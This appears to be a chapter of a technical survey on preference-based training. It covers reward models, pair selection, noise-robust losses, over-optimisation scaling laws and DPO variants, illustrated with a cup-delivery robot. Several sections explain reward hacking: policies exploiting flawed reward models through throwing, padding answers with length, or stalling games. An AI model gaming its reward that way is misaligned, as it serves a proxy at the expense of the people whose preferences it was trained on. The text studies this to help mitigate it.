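*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the version of this method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Developers first train a language model to imitate responses written by people, to get a starting policy. People then compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on these comparisons. The reward model is a language model with an added output that gives a complete response a single score. Finally, developers use proximal policy optimisation to train the policy to produce responses that score highly.

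The developers can also leave the policy's weights unchanged and use best-of-$n$ sampling, where the policy generates $n$ responses and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest.

Because the reward covers a complete response, developers don't have to decide whether people judge clips by partial return or regret. The reward model also starts from a pretrained language model, so it doesn't have to learn the meanings of words from the comparisons. Developers usually also add the penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

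### What the network has to get right without a feature list

No one had to define a backflip in terms of joint angles. In the cup delivery, the owner could teach the robot to avoid the laptop without mentioning laptops, as long as the network received camera images and the owner's answers favoured routes around the laptop.

But the comparisons must now cover the behaviour the policy will eventually reach. Suppose the owner has compared only careful deliveries, and the network has correctly learned to subtract half a point per second and two points for passing over the laptop. The 6-second route B scores −3. Throwing the cup across the room takes one second and scores −0.5 if the cup doesn't pass over the laptop. The network has learned no penalty for throwing because the owner has never seen a throw to compare.

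The network must also learn what the owner cares about, not something that happens to appear with it. If the laptop's screen was lit in every clip, "avoid bright rectangles" fits the owner's answers as well as "avoid laptops". A robot that learns the first rule will avoid a white tray and carry cups over a laptop whose screen is off.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Some comparisons improve the reward network more than others. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the human comparisons, and used their average as the reward. To choose what to ask next, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation of the ideal, which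 would be to estimate how much each comparison would improve the policy.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) replace the ensemble with one network and an estimate of its uncertainty. After training, they measure how steeply the loss rises when the last layer's weights change. If changing a weight barely raises the loss, many values of that weight fit the answers about equally well, so the weight is uncertain. This method, the Laplace approximation, gives a bell-shaped distribution over the last layer's roughly 512 weights.

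To choose a pair, the system draws a set of weights from that distribution and picks the response that scores highest under them. It then picks a second response, which can be another strong one or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much strength and uncertainty each count in the second choice.

They tested this on a 70-million-parameter language model, with another model answering in place of people. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.7% of unseen preferences correctly under the best setting, compared with 56.1% when the system chose pairs at random. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. All five settings beat random choice with both numbers of comparisons.

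At face value, 1,400 well-chosen comparisons produced a more accurate reward model than 3,500 random ones, a reduction of at least 60% in the comparisons needed. However, the larger test was a single run, and the accuracy with random pairs fell as the data grew, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference. All these accuracies are also close to the 50% expected from guessing. Cercola and colleagues didn't compare their method with ensemble disagreement on the language model, or measure whether a policy trained on the better reward model performed better.

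*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in a template, and chooses questions that together determine all the weights. Let $x$ be the difference in feature totals between the two trajectories in a question. The method looks for the set of questions that maximizes the determinant of $\sum x x^{\top}$, after adding a small constant matrix to the sum to keep the calculation stable.

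For the cup, the features are the time in seconds and the number of passes over the laptop. Comparing A with B gives $x = (-2, 1)$, and comparing B with C gives $(-3, 0)$. If we leave out the constant matrix, asking about B and C twice gives a determinant of 0, because neither answer gives any information about the laptop. Asking each question once gives a determinant of 9.

The method gathers a batch of trajectories before asking for any comparisons, so several people can answer at the same time. On a cart-pole balancing task with simulated answers, it performed at least as well as two versions that asked about every pair, and it needed significantly fewer questions. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of training rounds, so no method can save much in that case. The method also requires someone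 to supply the features, which gives up the main advantage of a reward network.

### A bounded loss for unreliable answers

Cross-entropy has a weakness when some answers are wrong. If the network is confident that one clip is better and the person chose the other, the loss is large and keeps pulling the network towards that answer. Muslimani and colleagues designed Soft-TAC, their smoothed form of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, to limit this pull. With $y = 1$ if the person prefers the first trajectory and $y = -1$ if they prefer the second, the loss for one comparison is

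$$L = 1 - y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big),$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two predicted returns and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference between them. The loss always lies between 0 and 2. It equals twice the probability that a Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of $1/(2\alpha)$ gives to the answer that the person did not choose.

Suppose the network puts one trajectory 5 points ahead and the person prefers the other.

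| Loss function | Loss | Pull on the predicted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.01 | 0.99 |
| Cross-entropy with 10% random answers | 2.88 | 0.11 |
| Soft-TAC with $\alpha = 1$ | 2.00 | 0.0002 |

Soft-TAC practically ignores such an answer. That is sensible if the person made a mistake, and harmful if the network did.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that Soft-TAC tolerates noise, which here means that wrong answers don't change which reward is best. Suppose people give the wrong answer to a certain comparison with probability $\eta$. A wrong answer turns a loss of $L$ into $2 - L$, so the expected loss is

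$$(1-\eta)L + \eta(2 - L) = 2\eta + (1 - 2\eta)L.$$

If $\eta$ is below one half, $L$ still has a positive multiplier, so a reward with $L = 0$ on every comparison remains the best, even if people err more often on some comparisons than on others.

The theorem requires people to be right more often than wrong about every pair. It holds for the average over all possible comparisons, so training on a small dataset can still produce a wrong reward model. The loss reaches 0 only as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. In that limit, almost every comparison stops affecting the reward model and training becomes impossible, so in practice $\alpha$ is finite.

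The theorem also requires that the network can represent a reward that orders every pair correctly. Otherwise its conclusion can fail. Suppose one reward misorders 40% of pairs, all of them easy to judge, and another misorders the remaining 60%, which are hard. The first reward is better. But if people err on 10% of the easy pairs and 40% of the hard ones, the multipliers are 0.8 and 0.2. The first reward's mistakes then count for 0.8 × 40 = 32 and the second's for 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the second reward fits the noisy answers better even though it misorders more pairs.

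Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only the right order, so in the limit every laptop penalty that orders the three cup routes correctly is equally good. Cross-entropy also learns from how often people make errors. If those errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, cross-entropy finds the right order too, given enough data.

Muslimani and colleagues compared the two losses on four tasks.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | p-value | Existing reward |
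|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, success rate | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Reacher (robot arm), return | −23.3 | −30.6 | 0.055 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (hopping robot), return | 1,011 | 991 | 0.40 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 0.003 | 276.0 |

The first three tasks used human judgements, and none showed a statistically significant difference. On the two robot tasks, both losses also produced far worse policies than the existing reward did.

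Soft-TAC clearly won only in the racing game, where the researchers labelled the comparisons by lap time, so human error can't explain the result. The reward had one adjustable weight, for progress along the track, and it ranked some pairs in the wrong order. Those pairs held the weight at 0.5 under cross-entropy, but Soft-TAC ignored them and the weight rose to 7.0. The bounded loss therefore helped with a reward that fitted the data badly, a case the theorem does not cover.

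The experiments also compared Soft-TAC with plain cross-entropy, without the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues added in 2017. That allowance already removes most of the influence of an answer the network is confident is wrong, so Soft-TAC's advantage might be smaller against a baseline that included it.

### Unfamiliar behaviour and fresh labels

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the timing of feedback matters by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. Wrong answers did not cause this, because the answers in this test came from the game's true reward. The comparisons covered only early behaviour, and the reward model learned only part of the true reward from them.

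Asking the owner for more comparisons during training corrects this kind of error. Once the cup robot starts throwing, the next pair of clips may include a throw, the owner will reject it, and the network will learn to penalise throwing. However, the robot has to make the mistake before anyone can object, so this method is better suited to a simulator than to a real kitchen.

The results for the hopping robot are consistent with this explanation. Muslimani and colleagues used a fixed dataset with an average of about 5,700 comparisons per rater, and their policies scored about 40% as much as policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the results of training on the true reward with 700 comparisons collected during training. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

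### Over-optimisation and its curves

When a language model is optimised against a reward model, its failures are rarely obvious. Its responses change gradually, and the reward model's score keeps rising even after true quality starts to fall. Measuring this with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its score as true quality and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised policies against these smaller models.

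Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true score followed one curve for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each curve. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

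Best-of-$n$ sampling, unlike reinforcement learning, is naturally limited in how far it can move from the original model, because its KL divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, grows very slowly with $n$. If quality peaked at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, it would return to its starting level only at about 24 million samples per prompt, which is hardly feasible in practice.

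Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models suffered less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes through the same data was no better than making one. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

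The same curve appears even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to policies trained directly on comparisons, with quality judged by GPT-4. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### How much drift the data can support

A developer also needs to know how the peak depends on the amount of feedback, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

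$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed.

The argument treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. No policy can reliably do better, because the data contain no information about the other responses. Concentrating on the best responses also requires the policy to drift from its starting point, and a divergence of $K$ allows a gain of at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The allowed drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since too little wastes information and too much risks over-optimisation.

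To test the formula, they treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true quality and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The pattern persisted when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. Quality therefore improves very slowly with more data. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about a quarter.

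The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when that model's labels were noisy. The test prompts were new, so none of the ranked responses had appeared in the comparisons. The theory therefore makes sense only if its "responses" stand for types of response that recur across prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and used no human labels. They also located each peak using the true score, which a developer could only estimate by collecting more human judgements.

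### Drift penalties and repeated rounds

Developers usually guard against over-optimisation by penalising the policy for drifting from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the reward model scored policies trained with the penalty higher than those trained without it, but their true quality was about the same. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can keep a policy near its peak true quality but can't raise that peak, and a developer who sets it badly will in effect stop training too soon or too late.

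Fresh labels could raise the peak. Suppose the developers split a training run that covers distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

The score from a single round would peak at $\beta d$. At the same distance, four rounds would add $\beta d \log 4 \approx 1.4\,\beta d$, more than doubling the score.

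Gao and colleagues derived this figure but did not measure it, and it is probably too optimistic. Their curve is infinitely steep at $d = 0$, which they acknowledge can't be right, and splitting training into short rounds relies on that part of the curve. They expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

### Correlates mistaken for causes

Some of the shortfall in quality comes from ordinary noise in the reward model. If its score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves, then the expected share of any increase in the score that is real is

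$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. But under this formula true quality keeps rising with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain why true quality eventually falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to features that stop indicating quality outside the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the responses people compared, the reward model learns to favour length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer improves them.

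A reward model can wrongly rely on length even within the range of the data. If people like informative answers, and informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model that scores answers by word count will predict preferences well, but a policy can raise its score by adding words without information. This is causal confusion, in which the model rewards a correlate of quality instead of its cause. Testing the reward model on more comparisons from the same source won't reveal the problem, because length predicts those preferences too. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, but they did not establish which of the two mechanisms was responsible.

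Correcting for length alone may not be enough. In the experiments on direct training from comparisons, a length penalty changed the trade-off between drift and quality but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. A policy that can no longer gain from length may exploit some other correlate of preference. Smaller models relied more on length.

Ensembles help with some of these errors. If four reward models have equally large and independent errors, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a quarter, and the share of the gain that is real in the example above rises from a half to four fifths. A more cautious method uses the lowest score from any member, which discourages the policy from giving responses on which the members disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. One of their sources, a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues,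 has the caveat in its title that ensembles "do not eliminate reward hacking".

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble can't remove an error that every network in it shares. If all the clips of the cup robot showed a laptop with a lit screen, every network may learn to avoid bright rectangles. They will then all rate passing over a sleeping laptop as safe, and a system that queries the owner only when its networks disagree will never ask about that case.

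## Training the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model

Reinforcement learning against a reward model takes a lot of computation, because it needs a second network and a steady supply of newly generated responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites these demands as the motivation for direct methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves.

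### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the 2023 method that made this approach popular, starts from the same goal as training with a reward model. For a given prompt, the policy should maximise its expected reward minus the penalty for drifting:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

Now define a policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

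$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Substituting that expression into the goal turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

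The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

A developer who knew the reward still couldn't use this formula to build a chatbot, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. DPO uses it in reverse. Any policy is the best one for some reward, and the third equation gives that reward. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $\beta \log Z$ terms cancel. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the predicted probability of the person's answer is

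$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big).$$

Training adjusts the policy to minimise the average of $-\log P$ over the recorded comparisons. The policy doesn't have to generate any text during training.

DPO treats $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as an implicit reward and fits it to the comparisons with the same loss that developers use for a separate reward model. DPO therefore still learns a reward, and the only difference is that this reward is a function of the policy's weights.

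The three cup routes show that training without a separate reward model loses nothing in an ideal case. Suppose the reference policy takes each route a third of the time and $\beta$ is 1.

| Route | Reward | Best share | Log of best share over reference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 23% | −0.37 |
| B | −3 | 63% | 0.63 |
| C | −4.5 | 14% | −0.87 |

B's log ratio is 1 higher than A's, and A's is 0.5 higher than C's, the same differences as between their rewards. Each log ratio is 3.63 above the corresponding reward, a constant that can't be determined from comparisons. With $\beta = 2$, the best shares would be 29% for A, 48% for B and 23% for C, and doubling their log ratios would give the same differences.

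The equivalence requires the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that can take on any set of probabilities, and comparisons that cover every response that matters. It also holds only at the end of training. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL penalty at the optimal solution but not during training, and they give this as a reason it overfits more easily than reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty.

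If the owner chose B over A every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards of A and B grows, so training drives the probability of A towards zero whatever the value of $\beta$. A variant called IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one that is lowest at a fixed gap, so training stops widening the gap once it reaches that size. Another variant, SimPO, drops the reference policy and divides each response's log probability by its length to counter a bias towards long answers.

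### Contrastive preference learning

In DPO, $Z$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Two clips of a robot usually pass through different situations, each with its own $Z$, so the constants don't cancel. Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this problem by assuming that people judge clips by regret rather than partial return.

With a reference policy, the argument goes as follows. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best expected return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V^*(s)$ the value of the situation itself, both counting the drift penalty. The best policy is then

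$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The advantage of an action is $Q^* - V^*$. Apart from the adjustment for the penalty, it is the action's regret with the sign reversed. Because $V^*$ already includes the constant for each situation, the advantage equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ exactly. The method adds these log ratios over each clip and applies the logistic function to the difference between the two totals.

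The two-second clips in which the robot moves towards its owner or away have regrets of 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of answers favour the approach. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that moves either way equally often, a policy that approaches with probability 0.88 each second gives the same prediction. Fitting the policy to the comparisons therefore produces a sensible policy in one step, without recomputing $V^*$ during training.

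Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, use an advantage-based choice model for diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps. They compare two movements by adding up the log ratios of the refinement steps. Since labelling single movements is laborious, they let people compare complete trajectories and assume that each movement in the preferred trajectory is probably better than the matching movement in the other. This is a strong assumption, because a robot that fumbles a cup, recovers and wins the comparison will learn to fumble slightly more often. Vatsa and colleagues also limit the influence of answers that conflict with the rest, and report that performance stays strong when 30% of the labels are corrupted.

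### SP3O and comparisons of segments

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume that people do something easier than judging regret: they add up the reward in a clip and then guess how the robot they are watching would do from there. If a segment has $L$ steps, its score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the viewer's imperfect estimate of the future return under the current reference policy. The chance of preferring one segment is the logistic function of the difference in scores. A viewer would still prefer the clip in which the cup gets closer to its owner, as long as this robot is more likely to deliver the cup from nearby.

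The algorithm runs the reference policy, cuts the runs into segments, pairs the segments at random and asks several people which one they prefer in each pair. If 40 out of 50 prefer the first segment, the estimated difference in score is $\log(40/10) = 1.39$. If all 50 agree, the estimate is infinite, so a working version needs some limit. The algorithm then makes the actions in the better segment more likely, in proportion to the estimated difference. It reweights each segment by how likely the new policy is to produce it compared with the reference policy, and clips these weights so that one batch of answers can't change the policy much. After several updates, the new policy becomes the reference policy and the cycle repeats.

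SP3O is more direct than DPO because it fits no reward, not even an implicit one. It also works in stochastic environments, and the two segments can start in different states.

Segment length involves a trade-off. If people view $N$ steps in total, the error in estimating a policy's value is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu,$$

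where $\nu$ is the largest possible error in the viewer's guess about the future. Long segments leave fewer pairs to compare, which increases the first term. Short ones rely heavily on the guess, which increases the second. In a simulated running task, the best length rose with the number of steps that people could view, as the bound suggests.

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that use no reward model, including online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training. They tested the methods on three simulated robots with runs of several lengths. On the longest runs, SP3O beat all the other methods on each robot with at least one of three segment lengths. They also trained a 6-billion-parameter language model to produce less toxic text, using single sentences as segments. SP3O did better than online DPO and about as well as P3O, the method it generalises. When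 the text samples grew from 64 to 256 tokens, SP3O learned faster, while online DPO and P3O learned more slowly.

These tests used only simulated preferences. For the robots, the simulated viewer judged a run's future by the reward it actually went on to collect, which is better foresight than a person would have. The method also needs many answers. With runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, the total works out at 4.5 million (900 pairs per update, 50 answers per pair and 100 updates). Christiano and colleagues needed 700 to train simulated robots with a reward model in 2017. The tasks and algorithms differ, but without a reward model to generalise from old answers, each new batch of behaviour needs new ones. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest an automated judge or a learned preference model, which may bring back the problems of a reward model.

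### A policy that can't express the reward

The derivation of DPO assumed that the policy could take on any probabilities. A real network has a limited number of weights, so changing one response's probability also changes others. Gopalan and colleagues show how badly this can turn out with three options worth 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and chooses the options in the proportions

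$$e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1.$$

The reference policy has $\theta = 0$ and chooses each option a third of the time, for a mean reward of 1. Raising $\theta$ favours option 1 at the expense of option 2, and lowering it does the opposite. With $\beta = 1$, the difference in implicit reward between any two options is a fixed multiple of $\theta$, and each pair requires a different value of $\theta$.

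| Pair | True difference in reward | Implicit difference | Value of $\theta$ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus 2 | −1 | $2\theta$ | −0.5 |
| 2 minus 3 | 2 | $-\theta$ | −2 |
| 3 minus 1 | −1 | $-\theta$ | 1 |

Two of the pairs push $\theta$ below zero, which would favour the best option. The third pushes it above zero, because option 1 is better than option 3 and the policy can reflect that only with a higher $\theta$. DPO trades these off, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons.

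Suppose the dataset has 5 comparisons of options 1 and 2, 5 of options 2 and 3, and 50 of options 3 and 1. At the minimum of the loss, the pulls from the three pairs must add up to zero:

$$10\,[\sigma(2\theta) - 0.27] + 5\,[0.88 - \sigma(-\theta)] + 50\,[\sigma(\theta) - 0.73] = 0.$$

The numbers 0.27, 0.88 and 0.73 are the true shares of answers that favour option 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 1 over 3. At $\theta = 0.4$ the terms are about 4.2, 2.4 and −6.6, so they cancel.

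| Training | $\theta$ | Shares of options 1, 2 and 3 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, counts 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.895 |
| DPO, 10 of each | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either set of counts | −0.50 | 19%, 51%, 30% | 1.20 |

With the uneven counts, the best option becomes the least likely and the policy ends up worse than it started. This happens because the policy is limited and how often each pair is compared is arbitrary. Noise and missing data can't be the cause, because the calculation uses the exact choice probabilities, minimises the loss exactly and includes every pair.

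A separate reward model with one number per option would recover the rewards 1, 2 and 0 from either dataset. Reinforcement learning would then choose $\theta$ to maximise the policy's penalised reward. This can't make the policy more flexible, but it will never choose a policy with a lower penalised reward than the reference.

### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the remedy proposed by Gopalan and colleagues, adds an adjustable correction $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response. Unrestricted corrections could fit every answer by themselves and leave the policy untrained. The method therefore allows only corrections that, to a first approximation, do not change which policy is best.

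In the example, a small increase in $\theta$ shifts probability from option 2 to option 1. Adding the same correction to both options doesn't change whether that shift raises the expected reward, so AuxDPO can add $a$ to options 1 and 2 and leave option 3 unchanged. The implicit rewards are then $\theta + a$, $-\theta + a$ and 0. Setting $\theta = -0.5$ and $a = 1.5$ makes them exactly 1, 2 and 0, which fits every comparison, so the counts no longer matter.

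The approximation is accurate only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference. Here $\beta$ is 1, and directly maximising the true reward minus the penalty gives $\theta \approx -1.0$ and a mean reward of about 1.42. AuxDPO moves the policy in the right direction but only about half as far as it should.

AuxDPO did better than DPO in all the main comparisons on language models, and often did better when only part of each network was trained. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO.

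It is less clear that the corrections helped for the reason the theory gives. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more weights than the dataset has responses, so probably only corrections of zero satisfy the restriction exactly. The implementation enforces the restriction loosely and is designed to keep the corrections away from zero. It also used about 82 gigabytes of memory on most of the processors, compared with 29 for DPO, which offsets some of the memory saved by having no reward model. The experiments do not compare the method with one that uses a separate reward model.

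### Why implicit rewards lean on surface wording

Even when a policy is flexible enough, its implicit reward may generalise differently from a separate reward model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, using the same comparisons and loss. The separate model scores a response using the network's internal representation of the complete response, whereas the implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of the response's tokens.

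In a simple test, the researchers wrote by hand four preferred responses that agreed with a statement and four rejected responses that disagreed with it. Separate reward models and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had almost completely reversed the ranking of the paraphrases.

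This is partly because probabilities have to add up to 1. If training makes "Yes" a more likely way to begin an answer, other likely first words must become less likely, and one of them may be "Sure". Making "No" less likely can also make "Nope" more likely. A separate reward model's scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. Its internal representations of "Yes" and "Sure" are similar because the words have similar meanings, so raising the score of one also raises the other's. Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-token responses and fixed internal representations, where an implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on tokens that weren't in the training data, while a separate model can rank them correctly.

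They then trained separate reward models and implicit rewards on a general chat dataset, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Separate reward models did better on new responses from the same dataset and on versions that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. Implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code. When trained on mathematics instead, the two kinds were about equally accurate on similar problems. Separate models were more accurate on mathematics with different wording, while implicit rewards did as well or better on chat and code. The weakness of implicit rewards is therefore specific to changes of wording.

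An older explanation was that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same network must also be able to write good answers. Researchers tested this with a puzzle that is easy to check but hard to solve, finding a round trip through a network of points that visits each point once. The implicit reward recognised correct solutions 99.3% of the time and the separate model 98.0%, although the policy behind the implicit reward never produced a correct solution. This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference policy. A correct answer whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, which is a high reward, but the policy will still almost never write it.

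These accuracy figures measure how well a DPO policy ranks responses, not the quality of the text it writes. A policy that has learned to write "call an ambulance now" does no harm by giving a lower implicit reward to "phone the emergency services immediately". The weakness matters more if developers use the policy to score other responses.

### When preferred answers become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log ratios, so it can fall even when the probability of the preferred response falls too. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses each start at 10%, and training moves the first to 5% and the second to 0.1%. With $\beta = 1$, the gap between their implicit rewards grows from 0 to 3.9, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.02. The total probability of all other responses rises from 80% to about 95%, and the comparison gives no information about whether those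 responses are good.

Training can lower the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. It can happen when the two responses have much in common, because lowering the probability of shared words and ideas affects both.

Some of these falls in probability are correct. Route A wins its comparisons with route C, but the best policy takes A 23% of the time, down from a third, because route B is better than both. A preferred response in a dataset may likewise be the better of two mediocre ones. A fall does harm when the probability moves to something worse, as it did from the best option in the three-option example.

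One variant, DPOP, adds a penalty that encourages a high probability for preferred responses. In the three-option example with uneven counts, it reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The policy ended at $\theta = 0.10$ with a mean reward of 0.969, and the best option still ranked last.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct methods still over-optimise, following much the same curve as methods that use a separate reward model. The policy has no separate score to exploit, but its implicit reward can keep fitting the comparisons better while its responses get worse.

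This can happen, for example, when a behaviour is missing from the data. Suppose the reference policy throws the cup 1% of the time and takes each of the three routes 33% of the time, and the owner has compared only the routes. DPO's loss then depends only on the proportions between the routes. A policy that takes them in the ratio 23:63:14 has the same loss whether it never throws the cup or throws it 90% of the time, so the training data doesn't prevent throwing from becoming more frequent.

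A separate reward model may also score throwing wrongly. In the earlier example, it gave a throw −0.5, higher than any of the routes. But reinforcement learning applies the drift penalty to whatever the policy does, which limits the damage. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy under that faulty reward still throws the cup about 19% of the time.

Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues about which comparisons each method needs to be sure of finding the best policy. DPO needs comparisons that cover the responses of every policy it might end up with, while reinforcement learning with fresh samples needs them to cover only the best policy's responses. The example of Gopalan and colleagues shows that even full coverage is not enough for DPO if the policy is limited.

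Two modifications target the gap. Iterative DPO collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses between rounds of training. A hybrid method keeps the fixed comparisons but adds a KL penalty measured on the policy's own responses. The hybrid method needs no new human answers, but the policy must again generate text during training.

### When each route wins

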